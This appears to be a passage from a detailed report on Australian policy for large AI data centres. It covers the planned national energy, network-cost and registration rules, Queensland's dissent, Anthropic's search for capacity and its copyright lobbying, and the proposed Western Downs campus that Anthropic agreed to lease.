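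The government at first said it did not need a new law, but it soon changed its mind and announced mandatory rules on 15 July. Ayres had told Karvelas that companies were "racing to meet the Expectations" because they wanted government support, and that legislation would not "add real compulsion" when projects already need approval to proceed. He also told Sara, as evidence of progress, that Microsoft was underwriting 300 MW of renewable generation, though one willing company is weak evidence of what a reluctant one would do. By August, Ayres was calling federal legislation "absolutely crucial".

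Hastie (2026), the opposition's shadow minister for industry and sovereign capability, called the policy "fanciful" in *Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*. He argued that data centres need constant power from coal, gas or nuclear plants, and that Australia would be a great place to invest only with the right energy settings. This would be a serious objection if each data centre had to run on its own wind and solar farms, but under the Expectations a developer can draw power from the grid at all hours and offset that demand with new clean supply. The grid still needs other sources of power on a windless night, however, and the Expectations do not require each developer to pay for enough storage to meet that need.

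The Strategist's *Capturing the data centre gold rush is a strategic imperative for Australia* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned the government not to overestimate its leverage and overburden investors. Data Centres Australia, a lobby group whose members include Zerra, objected to the exemption for on-site data centres, according to Information Age's *Government data centre expectations spark backlash*. The group said these centres hold about 80% of computing capacity and can be up to 67% less energy efficient than purpose-built facilities. Google, which had just paused plans for an A$20 billion Australian hub, welcomed the Expectations but said it was worried about tax.

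In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton said that people who thought the terms would drive investors away had "the logic exactly backwards". Data centres last for decades, and he considers public anger a greater danger to them than the cost of new power supply. He cited estimates that community opposition in the United States had blocked US$18 billion of projects and delayed another US$46 billion. In the Sydney Institute speech, he drew a similar lesson from Ireland, where regulators required new domestic renewable supply only after the grid around Dublin had run short of capacity.

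These examples show that opposition can stop data centres. They support the Expectations less strongly, because the Expectations can reassure people only if developers follow them. Seven months after the launch, The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026) reported a growing backlash against data centres in Australia, while the Business Council said developers already engaged effectively with local communities.

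## The planned national law on large data centres

Less than four months after publishing the Expectations, the government announced that it would replace them with binding rules. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a single set of Australian standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory".

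The next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, which usually means promising to buy the output of a planned wind or solar farm for long enough that a bank will lend the money to build it. They would also have to pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they took out. Albanese called this being "net-generators, not net-users". They would have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure, and they should not compete with new housing for land.

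Albanese argued that the government had to act quickly because AI companies' need for land, energy and computing power gives Australia bargaining power only until they have built "whatever they want, wherever they want". The prime minister set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet that day to coordinate the design of the standards with Ayres and Charlton. He aimed to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027.

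### From the July speech to the October rule proposal

Energy ministers had started work on the electricity rules before the speech. In May they agreed that data centres should fully offset their demand with new renewable generation and firming, such as batteries. Only Queensland withheld its support, according to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules* (2026). The ministers asked the AEMC how to make this an obligation.

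When the governments met again on 28 July, the Northern Territory joined Queensland in opposing the plan, as PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks* reported. The other governments agreed to make data centres invest in additional renewable generation in their own state or territory, "unless the jurisdiction opts out of this requirement". It is unclear whether a state could opt out of the whole obligation or only of the condition that the wind or solar farm be in the same state.

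On 5 August the AEMC published its advice, and Chris Bowen, the federal minister for climate change and energy, told the National Press Club that states could add stricter requirements to the national standards but could not weaken them. Bowen said the Commonwealth would pass laws to stop dissenting governments from letting large data centres run on fossil fuels, according to PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements*.

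Three weeks later the government softened its position. The day before National Cabinet met on 26 August, AEMO forecast that data centres would use about 13% of grid electricity by 2036, a share it had previously not expected until after 2050, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan*. The leaders agreed to develop consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use. W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) reports that they left the requirement for new renewable generation out of their statement. All nine governments therefore support an energy standard but have not all agreed on what it should be.

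The Commonwealth began consulting on the details in September. *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), proposed requirements for comment rather than the text of a bill. They cover energy, water, costs to consumers, community engagement and skills. A separate group of conditions for AI training covers security, investment in local capability and support for writers, artists and journalists. In July Albanese had said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control. A company that leased a building only for inference might avoid the training conditions, but it could face them if it also trained models there.

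International Business Times was still reporting the consultation as news on 6 October, in *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). At the end of that month, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026) reported that Bowen had proposed a change to the electricity market rules. By early December the government had not introduced the bill.

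### Queensland's objection

The Queensland government wants a technology-neutral standard, which would let data centres use coal or gas power as well as renewables. Queensland and the Northern Territory both own power stations, so they have a commercial interest in the rule. Developers including Beetaloo Energy have proposed gas-powered AI data centres in the Northern Territory, according to W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements*.

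Using existing power stations may be cheaper and faster than building new ones. But unless an existing station has spare capacity, a large data centre that uses its output leaves less electricity for other customers. The Commonwealth also wanted to stop states from competing for data centres by offering easier energy rules.

Bowen set out the compromise on 28 August. He told the ABC that there would be "no exceptions and no carve-outs", according to *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (Reid, Solia and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm MinterEllison. The only change was that a state-owned electricity company could apply to the Commonwealth if it believed it could supply a data centre more cheaply than renewables could.

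Commentators disagreed about how much Bowen had conceded. George (2026), in *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable-powered data centres*, described Queensland and the Northern Territory as winning the final say over how new data centres get their power. Bowen's own words describe a narrower concession, because a company that has to apply can presumably be refused. Reid and colleagues write that "jurisdictions" may apply, but Bowen referred to the state-owned company. Under Bowen's wording, neither a private power station nor the data centre's developer could apply.

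The government has not explained how it would judge an application. To make a fair comparison, it would have to decide whether the cost of renewables includes the batteries that firm them, and whether an old coal plant's price includes the repairs it will need over a 15-year contract. It is also unclear whether a successful application would remove only the duty to support new renewables, or the duty to secure firm power as well.

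A tenant in Queensland could benefit from the exception only if it or its landlord bought electricity from the state's company. That electricity might be cheaper, but a contract for existing coal power could satisfy the law and still fall short of the Expectations, which call for new and additional clean supply. Anthropic said in the MOU that it would follow the Expectations.

### Whether Canberra can overrule a state

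Reid and colleagues point out that the Commonwealth does not have primary jurisdiction over electricity. Before the compromise, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that legislating over Queensland's refusal raised constitutional questions. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) also doubted Bowen's claim that the Commonwealth could override the states.

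Some parts of the plan would probably be easier to enact than others. The Commonwealth already runs a certificate scheme for renewable electricity, the Renewable Energy Target, so a federal law requiring data centres to buy certificates would follow a familiar model. Adding obligations to the National Electricity Law would be harder because Queensland could refuse to agree to the change.

AEMC therefore gave ministers two routes. They could pass a federal law on certificates and put the other obligations in the National Electricity Rules, which AEMC can change by itself. Or they could put everything in one package that also amended the National Electricity Law. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) considers the first, staged route more likely because of Queensland's dissent.

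One drawback of the staged route is that it would rely on existing penalties under the rules, which AEMC warned may be inadequate. AEMC listed as a benefit that states might be able to opt out of the firm-power obligation. Queensland could use an opt-out to weaken the scheme within its borders without blocking it elsewhere.

### The obligations in outline

The AEMC recommended the first four measures in the table. It is handling the last two as separate rule changes. They would generally apply to the data centre's owner.

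| Measure | What the data centre must do | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable certificates | Hand over certificates from new generators for the electricity it used in the past year | Clean Energy Regulator | A charge for each missing certificate, for example twice the market price |
| Firm power | Show in advance that contracts, storage or flexible demand cover its load | Australian Energy Regulator | Time to fix the gap, then a civil penalty and early disconnection in a shortage |
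| Registration | Register with AEMO and send it live data | AEMO, with the Australian Energy Regulator handling breaches | A civil penalty |
| Flexible demand | Nothing compulsory, but it can agree to cut its use in return for a faster connection | Network company and Australian Energy Regulator | Existing penalties for breaching a connection agreement |
| Staying connected | Keep drawing power through certain grid disturbances | Network company, AEMO and Australian Energy Regulator | Enforcement of the technical standards in its connection agreement |
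| Network costs | Pay for the upgrades it causes and give financial security | Network company | The network company can use the security but cannot pass the loss to other customers |

### Certificates from new renewable generators

A REGO certificate (Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin) records that a particular generator produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and when. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so its owner would hand over 876,000 certificates to offset all its use. On-site solar panels or batteries would reduce the number. The owner could buy certificates on the market or get them through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a generator's output.

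Only certificates from new generators would count, at least after a transitional period. The AEMC would treat a project as new if it had not yet reached financial close, the point at which its lenders commit their money. New projects would include wind and solar farms that had already won a federal revenue guarantee under the Capacity Investment Scheme. The data centre would not have to prove that the project depended on its money.

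Some of the eligible wind and solar farms would probably have gone ahead anyway. AEMC reasons that requiring data centres to buy certificates raises the price until further projects become profitable. That works only if data centres need more certificates than the farms that would have gone ahead anyway would have supplied. PV Tech reported that Sam Markham of Fluence, a battery company, warned of a worse outcome, in which a data centre buys certificates from existing solar farms and adds no capacity. AEMC would allow such purchases temporarily, because a data centre takes less time to build than a wind farm.

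The scheme for these certificates opened in November 2025, and nine months later only one company, Ecovantage, had registered any, according to the Australian Energy Council's *Will data centres give REGOs life?* (2026). Early buyers may have few sellers to choose from and little idea of a normal price.

How much a data centre must offset is also undecided. Albanese's promise of "net-generators" implies at least 100%, but the AEMC mentioned 70% as an example of a simple fixed share and suggested that each state could set its own share.

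The proposed penalty may not deter a large AI company. If certificates cost A$20 each, a price chosen only for illustration, the owner of the 100 MW data centre would pay about A$35 million for handing over none. That is small compared with the cost of the chips inside, and an owner in a hurry might accept it. AEMC warned that companies must not be able to treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Ireland has a stronger sanction. Grid operators can reduce the power a new data centre may draw if, after a six-year transition, it doesn't meet 80% of its annual demand from Irish renewables.

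### Contracts for firm power

Certificates match energy over a period, but they do not ensure enough power on a still winter evening. To address this, the AEMC's second recommendation is that the data centre estimate its load before each year of operation, or every few years, and show the Australian Energy Regulator that it has arranged enough firm supply.

The regulator would rate each contract for firmness. An agreement to buy whatever a solar farm produces would score low. A contract for a fixed quantity would score higher, as would the right to use someone else's battery, or a "cap", which pays the buyer when the wholesale price goes above A$300 per megawatt-hour. Some of the contracts would have to be with new generators or storage. Caps bought on an exchange could not meet that part of the obligation, because nobody can trace them to a specific new plant.

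AEMC counted gas turbines as firm power, along with batteries, pumped hydro and agreements to cut demand, although ministers could exclude particular technologies. The regulator might give little or no credit for emergency diesel generators that take no part in the market. It might also give less credit for a contract with a plant in another state, because the power lines between states can reach capacity. This would favour Queensland batteries and gas plants as suppliers to a campus in that state.

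An owner would have to return to the regulator if its load grew by more than a certain percentage. A landlord could have to do this several times as its tenant installed more chips. The lease would need to provide for this, because the landlord cannot arrange firm supply for growth the tenant has not forecast.

A data centre that still lacked enough firm contracts after a chance to fix the gap would go on a list of customers to cut off early when the grid runs short. Bowen's proposal in October included a similar threat, according to Hannam. For a company serving AI models to paying customers, losing power on a hot evening could be worse than a fine. AEMC found in its consultation that developers care most about how quickly they can get approval, build and connect, which also suggests that sanctions affecting supply would influence them more than modest charges.

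### Registration and flexible demand

AEMO cannot currently see in real time what every large data centre is doing. Registration would give it live data and better forecasts. It would also let AEMC impose obligations on data centres, as it can on other registered participants. Owners would not have to bid in the wholesale market, but they might have to obey AEMO's directions in an emergency, including directions to use less power.

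The AEMC decided against making flexible demand compulsory in normal conditions because some data centres serve hospitals and banks, and many operators do not control their customers' computers. It proposed incentives instead. A data centre could get a faster connection if it agreed to reduce its load when the local network was congested, or if it located beside an existing solar farm or behind a new battery. Its certificate and firm-power obligations would also be smaller.

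The prime minister's announcement was less cautious, saying that large data centres would be legally required to "reduce power when needed to strengthen the grid". Texas already requires new data centres of 75 MW or more to accept cuts or switch to backup generation when the system is under stress. If Australia did the same, a tenant would want to know before signing a lease how many hours a year it could lose. Mallesons also ask whether landlords would lower the service level they guarantee, or install batteries to maintain it.

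### Staying connected during grid disturbances

Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries and backup generators when the voltage dips. If many do this together, the sudden loss of demand can push the grid's voltage and frequency out of their safe range and trigger further failures. In July 2024, a single fault in the American state of Virginia led 60 data centres to drop 1,500 MW of demand at once, according to AEMC (2026).

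AEMC published a draft rule in March 2026 that would require large data centres to "ride through" certain disturbances. W.Media's *Australia moves to tighten grid rules for data centres* explained that they would have to stay connected and restore their consumption within a set time. The draft raised the size at which the new rules apply from 5 MW to 30 MW and would not be retrospective, according to Renew Economy. Network companies would have discretion over data centres between 30 and 100 MW. All the standards would apply automatically to data centres above 100 MW and to any connected directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. AEMC planned to publish the final rule in October 2026.

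Reid and colleagues note that staying on the grid during a disturbance could affect the uptime that data centre operators promise their customers. An on-site battery could absorb the disturbance and protect the computers. An AI company that brings its own chips would need to check that the chips and the landlord's equipment can tolerate the same disturbances.

### Who pays for the network

Bowen lodged two requests with the AEMC to change how network companies recover the cost of serving data centres. The requests cover seven gaps in the present rules. Pinsent Masons' *What Australia's new data centre rules will mean for planning and environment* reports that the minister's principle was "causer pays".

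The first request is mostly about data centres connected to local distribution networks, as most in Australia are. They would pay for upgrades to the main transmission grid that their demand causes or brings forward. They would also provide security, such as a bank guarantee, in case they never used the capacity they had requested. For example, if a network company spent A$200 million on a line and substation for a campus whose developer then went bankrupt, under the proposal the company could not add the unused equipment to the assets for which it charges households.

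The second request deals with data centres that connect directly to the transmission grid, as a very large campus is likely to do. These data centres would probably pay for upgrades under a formula, such as a charge per megawatt or per kilometre of line. They would also contribute to state energy schemes that distribution customers now pay for. Anyone who later used an upgrade would repay part of its cost to whoever first paid for it.

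Both requests matter to a tenant even though the landlord holds the connection. A larger bank guarantee raises the landlord's costs before the building earns any rent, and the landlord will try to recover them. The first request would also make network companies publish each proposed data centre's developer, site, capacity and planning status. They would not have to name its customers, so a company could still lease capacity without appearing on the list.

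New South Wales has gone further with a bill introduced on 5 August. It would let the state's energy minister declare an "access scheme" for all or part of the state and allow or prohibit grid connections there for loads of 5 MW or more. Fees would have to cover the cost of the network infrastructure those customers need. According to Mansour and colleagues, the state's transmission company had already made several of the proposed national obligations a condition of connecting. Neither measure applies in Queensland, but the transmission company's conditions show how a network company can impose such terms by contract before a national law exists. Mallesons expect other networks to do the same.

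### Expected dates

The federal bill is due in early 2027. AEMC expects data centres to start handing over certificates about 12 months after the legal groundwork is complete, which would be around mid-2028 if Parliament passed the law in mid-2027. Firm contracts, registration and the new connection process would take 24 to 36 months from a formal request to change the rules. AEMC would use half that time to write the rules, and AEMO and the Australian Energy Regulator would use the other half to prepare. If the request were made at the end of 2026, these obligations would start between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. AEMC called its dates indicative.

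The rule on network costs could come sooner, since a standard rule change takes 6 to 12 months. The second request may take longer because it is more complex. A Queensland campus that opened in stages could therefore face higher network charges first, then certificates, then firm-power checks a year or more later.

### What the government has not decided

The government has not said how large a data centre must be for the law to cover it. AEMC suggested its 30 MW threshold as a starting point for registration. Any plausible figure would cover the 1,440 MW proposed at Western Downs. The threshold matters more to a company leasing space in a smaller building, and to a campus if the law counts each building or each tenant's share separately. AEMC also raised the possibility of heavier obligations for larger loads.

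If certificates only had to match electricity use over a whole year, the 100 MW data centre could buy all 876,000 from solar farms, even though it runs all night. If the law divided the day into three equal periods, the owner would need 292,000 from each, and the night-time ones would have to come from wind or another source that runs after dark. Hourly matching would be stricter still, but the AEMC rejected it as too complex and costly. It recommended peak and off-peak periods instead, perhaps with a third in between. Yearly matching would probably be the cheapest option for a tenant in sunny Queensland, but it would do the least for supply after sunset.

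AEMC recommended making the data centre's owner liable, who could then share the work and cost with tenants by contract. But it listed the definition of the liable party as an open question for firm power, and Reid and colleagues consider it unclear whether the obligation will fall on the owner, the operator or someone else. If the owner is liable, the lease determines what the tenant pays, whereas a liable tenant needs its own energy contracts and deals with the regulators itself. Mallesons suggest some tenants might be able to buy power and firming more cheaply than their landlord. Anthropic signed its Queensland lease in September, two months after Albanese's speech, so both parties could have agreed who would bear the cost of a new law.

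**Projects already under way.** The AEMC advised against retrospective obligations and would apply the certificate rule to data centres that connect to the grid after the law commences. In earlier reforms, regulators exempted projects based on whether they had made a connection enquiry, lodged an application or received an offer. Bowen's requests on network costs contain no transitional terms. Mallesons expects the government to prefer broad coverage that includes data centres now applying to connect.

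This could decide whether the main obligations apply to Western Downs. A campus without planning approval in early 2027 seems unlikely to be drawing power when the law commences, but its developer might by then hold a connection offer or contract that qualifies for an exemption. The Queensland government's delay to the planning decision makes Parliament more likely to see the federal bill before construction starts.

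## How Anthropic looked for capacity in Australia

Anthropic began asking Australian developers for data centre space before it signed the MOU. Developers lodged their first proposals in March 2026 and met company executives in Canberra in April, the *Australian Financial Review* (AFR) reported three months later. In March, Anthropic also approached the New South Wales government about much more capacity and sought talks with federal officials about copyright law, which affects whether it can train models in Australia. The search had gone further than the word "exploring" in its April announcement suggested.

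### The approach to New South Wales

On 18 March Dena Jacobs, an executive director at the state agency Infrastructure NSW, wrote to senior public servants about a visit to Sydney by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People Matters' *Anthropic's 5GW NSW AI data centre plan puts jobs and workforce strategy* reports that Jacobs told them Amodei wanted to discuss "opportunities to locate up to 5GW of AI training capacity in NSW", possibly outside Sydney. Five gigawatts is about three times the combined capacity of all data centres now operating in Australia.

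Jacobs was arranging a conversation rather than passing on a proposal for a particular site. Nothing on that scale had followed by September, when Anthropic signed its first long-term Australian lease, in Queensland. Anoulack Chanthivong, the New South Wales minister for innovation, science and technology, said only that the state "continues to welcome investment from leading technology companies". New South Wales has since promised to assess applications within 75 days if developers fund extra water and energy supply.

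In June the ABC television program *Four Corners* reported the same figure from anonymous industry sources. They said senior Anthropic representatives had told them the company wanted 5 GW of new capacity by 2030 to help train its models, and 20 GW in the longer term (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic would not comment on the figures, and the federal government said discussions were "commercial in confidence". The New South Wales email makes the 5 GW figure more credible, because an official had written it down three months before the broadcast. The 20 GW figure comes only from the anonymous sources. The two reports of 5 GW probably describe one requirement, since a company looking for land would naturally make the same request to several governments.

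Running constantly, 5 GW of computers would use about 44 TWh a year, more than the 33.7 TWh in AEMO's central forecast for all data centres on the eastern grid in 2036. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist of Australia, told the program that 20 GW would require the country to generate about 60% more electricity than it does now. He said this would be hard in ten years and "extremely difficult" in five.

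In its statement to the program, Anthropic said it planned to "cover our own costs", bring new generation online and adjust its demand to help the grid. This was a shorter version of its American promise on electricity costs, without the percentages.

### The July tender

On 5 July the AFR published details of a confidential tender. According to the summary in w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026), Anthropic wanted a long-term development partner to deliver a campus of more than 1.4 GW, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. Unusually for a tenant, it was also prepared to share the development risk if nobody had yet secured a suitable site.

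Applicants had to answer an 11-point checklist covering their finances, land, experience, energy supply and security. According to the AFR, as quoted in *Anthropic's $21.6b Aussie grab* (Switzer, 2026), Anthropic asked whether an applicant's land could hold four or more buildings away from homes and schools, and how the applicant had met the energy needs of projects above 300 MW. Few Australian companies could have had much experience at that size, since the country's operating data centres average about 10 MW.

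The AFR reported that the tender was sent to CDC Data Centres, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, IREN and Stack. It expected no decision for at least six weeks and said Anthropic might split the work among four or five providers, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026). Switzer's summary names CDC as the favourite for the largest share. None of this was a commitment by Anthropic, which declined to comment.

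The first lease went to a campus planned by Zerra DC, which was not among the five. The lease still looks like a result of the tender, because the list may have been incomplete and the campus's planned 1.44 GW is very close to the tender's figure, though the match in size does not prove it.

The 2027 deadline was already ambitious in July, because data centres usually take years to reach full load and Anthropic asked for 1 GW within 18 months. Western Downs will almost certainly miss it, because the planning decision alone has slipped into 2027.

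### What the US$15 billion would pay for

Several reports described the tender as a US$15 billion investment by Anthropic. Switzer wrote that the company was "set to spend" A$21.6 billion (US$15 billion). In a more careful account, w.media reported Anthropic's estimate that a project of this size could need US$12 billion to US$15 billion in debt and equity. Anthropic was asking prospective partners how they would raise the money.

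US$15 billion for 1.4 GW is about US$10.7 million per megawatt. That would probably cover the buildings and their electrical and cooling equipment, but not the costly AI chips. Anthropic's total spending on a full campus could therefore be much larger than US$15 billion, though it could spend almost nothing on construction if it leased the data centres.

Anthropic also acknowledged in the tender documents that credit agencies rated it below investment grade, meaning they saw a considerable risk that it would fail to pay its debts. A tenant's rating matters to a landlord because banks that lend for construction rely on the tenant's rent for repayment. Anthropic asked applicants to explain how they would secure financing despite its rating.

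By July Anthropic was also advertising several Australian jobs in data centre engineering and operations, according to w.media. Zhao Ying of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that it was hiring electrical engineers and procurement staff too, in both Australia and Japan. A company that only rented computing from a cloud provider would have little need for such staff, so the jobs suggest that Anthropic meant to run its own equipment in the region. The Japanese vacancies show that it was looking beyond Australia.

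### Why Australia

Officials thought energy was the main attraction. In the briefing for 1 April, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the "potential for cost-effective renewable energy" drew Anthropic to Australia. Cheap wind and solar power matters more to Anthropic because it has promised to help bring new generation online for its data centres.

Olivia Shen, who directs the strategic technologies program at the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, also pointed to Australia's land and stable democracy. Discussing the New South Wales emails, Shen told the ABC that uncertain regulation and "a lot of local opposition to data centres" in the United States gave Anthropic reason to spread its computing elsewhere, according to the USSC. As an example of that opposition, Zhao cites the developer QTS, which had just abandoned an 850-hectare project in Virginia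 after residents objected and went to court. Neither Shen nor Zhao speaks for Anthropic, but their explanation fits what the company had told the Australian government about building in other democracies.

Access to chips is another reason. Ed Santow of the Human Technology Institute told *Four Corners* that AI companies need a country not covered by US restrictions on chip sales. Australia's position is good but not entirely secure. w.media reported that US export controls briefly cut Australian companies off from Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June, and that access returned on 1 July.

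Local demand probably matters less for a campus this large. Anthropic said in June that Australia ranked first in the world for use of Claude relative to its working-age population, which is a reason to run inference nearby. But Australia's population is small, and both reports of 5 GW were about training, which does not need to be near users.

Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, called the 1.4 GW tender a "significant step-change in demand" but warned that the investment might not proceed. Dennett said the outcome would depend on firmed energy supply, the speed of grid connections and planning approvals, according to Capital Brief's *'Turning point': Anthropic's Australian ambitions collide with copyright wall*.

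### Why Anthropic leased

The April briefing did not explain why Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States, but some reasons are fairly clear. A developer already knows the landowners, councils and network companies. Anthropic had a low credit rating, so it would have paid high interest on money it borrowed to build.

Leasing only partly solves the credit problem, as the tender showed, because the landlord's lenders worry about the same tenant. In the United States, Anthropic had discussed financial support from Google, one of its investors, to help secure leases. Sydney Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* attributes this to *The Information*, which reported on 11 June that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 GW of American capacity. The Australian search was therefore part of a wider move towards leased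 buildings that Anthropic would operate itself.

OpenAI had also worked with a local developer. Under its December 2025 memorandum with NEXTDC, the Australian company would build a A$7 billion data centre at its site in Eastern Creek, Sydney. The New South Wales government welcomed the project in Paul Scully MP's *Minns Labor Government welcomes OpenAI's investment to NSW* (2025). NEXTDC was an established operator in the country's largest data centre market, whereas Anthropic signed its first lease with a developer planning a new campus on farmland.

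### What Anthropic asked for on copyright

To train a model, a company copies huge amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. Australian law requires permission from the rights holders for copying done in Australia. A company can largely avoid this requirement by training its models abroad and using its Australian data centres only for inference. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, complained that he would have to "cut a deal with every single recording artist in the entire world" to train a model in the country.

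Technology companies wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy copyrighted works for machine analysis without permission. The federal government rejected the Tech Council's proposal for one in 2025, before it signed any agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic raised copyright repeatedly during the MOU talks. In November 2025 a senior official gave the company a contact in the Attorney-General's Department, which handles copyright. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic asked ministerial staff for a call about "issues related to model training", according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Other emails from the department show that later that month Anthropic offered to bring its copyright specialists to Canberra and asked to meet officials from both departments.

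Before Charlton met Amodei in February, government officials wanted to understand how Australian copyright law affected Anthropic's business and what the company had tried "outside the Copyright Act", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026). Anthropic took little part in the formal review. The Attorney-General's Department received 57 submissions when it consulted its copyright and AI reference group, but Anthropic was not a member of the group and did not make a submission, according to Treasury.

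A Treasury briefing for Treasurer Jim Chalmers, who met Amodei in April, is the clearest evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. Officials noted Anthropic's argument that a "long tail" of small rights holders made it hard to find and pay everyone. They disputed its view that American law already allows training as "fair use", calling the matter "not settled".

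Anthropic was reportedly offering a pool of money for content in return for a simple way to make overall deals with owners, according to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026), so it may not have been asking to use the material for free. Such a scheme would address the "long tail" by replacing thousands of negotiations with one payment. Artists could still object if they had no right to refuse or thought the pool too small.

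### Whether the investment depended on it

In the Treasury briefing, officials expected Anthropic to say that investment in "AI model development capability and associated infrastructure, like data centres" was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". They were predicting what Amodei would say at the meeting, so the briefing does not show that he said it. The expected statement was also mainly about model development, and "clarity" could mean a workable licensing system as well as a copyright exception.

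The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* goes further and applies the condition to the US$15 billion project in the tender. The sentence it quotes from the briefing mentions neither a sum of money nor the tender. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, similarly described Anthropic and other companies as "dangling" billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright carve-out.

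Anthropic signed the Queensland lease in September without winning a change in copyright law, so it did not make that change a condition for every Australian data centre. This is probably because it can use the campus for inference under the present rules. Copyright law could still limit how much more capacity it wants, particularly the 5 GW for training.

### How creators and media companies answered

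Opponents of a copyright exception thought AI companies were using the data centres to bargain for one. On 1 July the independent senator David Pocock told the Senate that AI companies had offered ministers the "ultimate dirty deal", and said it would be reckless to sell out creators for "a couple of hundred billion dollars in datacentres". The government called the claims inaccurate. Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* reports that the AFR then described Anthropic as pushing for a deal of this kind.

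Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens senator who chairs a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, said companies that want copyrighted material should "pay for it like everyone else does" (Australian Greens, *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI*, 2026). Dean Ormston, head of the music royalty body APRA AMCOS, told *Four Corners* that weaker copyright rules would amount to theft. Jennifer Mills, chair of the Australian Society of Authors, said writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work (The Queenslander, *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town*, 2026).

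In the same article, however, Professor Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, thought the companies were lobbying for a legal precedent to use elsewhere, and doubted that they would put much money into training models in Australia. If Walsh is right, a copyright concession might bring in less investment than its supporters hope. But an OpenAI executive warned in September that the company could not invest in Australian training centres under the existing copyright rules.

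Some media organisations were more open to selling. Hugh Marks, who runs the ABC, said Anthropic was negotiating to pay for the broadcaster's content and was especially interested in radio and audio. Anthropic denied being in commercial negotiations, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content* (2026).

### What the government decided

The government told Anthropic that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception, and it kept to that position in public. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reported that on 15 July Albanese promised to strengthen copyright protection and rejected free use of Australian work. The speech did not settle how licensing would work, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described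 copyright reform as unresolved.

Two months later, a leaked document from the Attorney-General's Department showed that the Labor government was considering a compromise, which Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described as "allowing training on local content". AI companies could do this unless rights holders opted out, and those who opted out would lose the income. This would give artists a form of control, as Albanese had promised, but each artist would have to act to use it. It would also remove most of the need to find small rights holders one by one, which was Anthropic's main complaint. Hanson-Young called it a "cop out" and said the companies should have to ask first.

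## The Western Downs project and Anthropic's lease

The campus where Anthropic signed to lease capacity would stand on 725.5 hectares at Kogan, about 37 km north-west of Dalby. The Wambo Cattle Company owns the land, which has a feedlot for 24,000 cattle. The feedlot was still operating in October, when *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) described the local mayor driving past 16,000 cattle at feeding time to reach the proposed site behind the feedlot.

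Craze (2026) reports in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland's West* that the campus would replace the feedlot. The data centre floorspace would cover less than 3% of the property, even if it were all on one level. The developer chose the site partly because it is about 600 metres from Braemar, a major substation. The local planning scheme also sets the area aside for heavy industry.

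### Four buildings and a substation

A project company, WDDP Pty Ltd, lodged the development application with Western Downs Regional Council in August 2026. w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) has the fullest summary. The company plans four data centre buildings in four stages, each with 360 MW of IT capacity. Data Center Map's *Western Downs Digital Park* lists them as 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.

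Each building would have 36,000 square metres of data centre floor, so the computers would draw an average of 10 kW per square metre. One building would have roughly the same power capacity as AirTrunk's whole SYD3 campus in western Sydney. According to Craze, AirTrunk announced that campus in 2021 at a little over 320 MW and billed it as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China.

Four times 36,000 square metres is 144,000, but the application lists about 195,000 square metres of data centre floorspace in total. The larger figure may include plant rooms, offices and loading areas, which take up a lot of space in an air-cooled building.

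Electricity would arrive at 275 or 330 kilovolts through campus-owned switching stations. Substations would step it down to 33 kilovolts, and underground cables would carry it to the buildings. The first stage consists of building 1A, a 540 MVA substation and a "battery-backed power conditioning system". Such a system can carry the load only briefly if the grid fails. w.media describes the batteries but no backup generators, so it is unclear how the campus would keep running through a long power cut.

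The application also covers a concrete batching plant and a temporary village for construction workers, which suggests that there is little concrete supply or accommodation nearby.

### Why reports give both 1.44 GW and 2.16 GW

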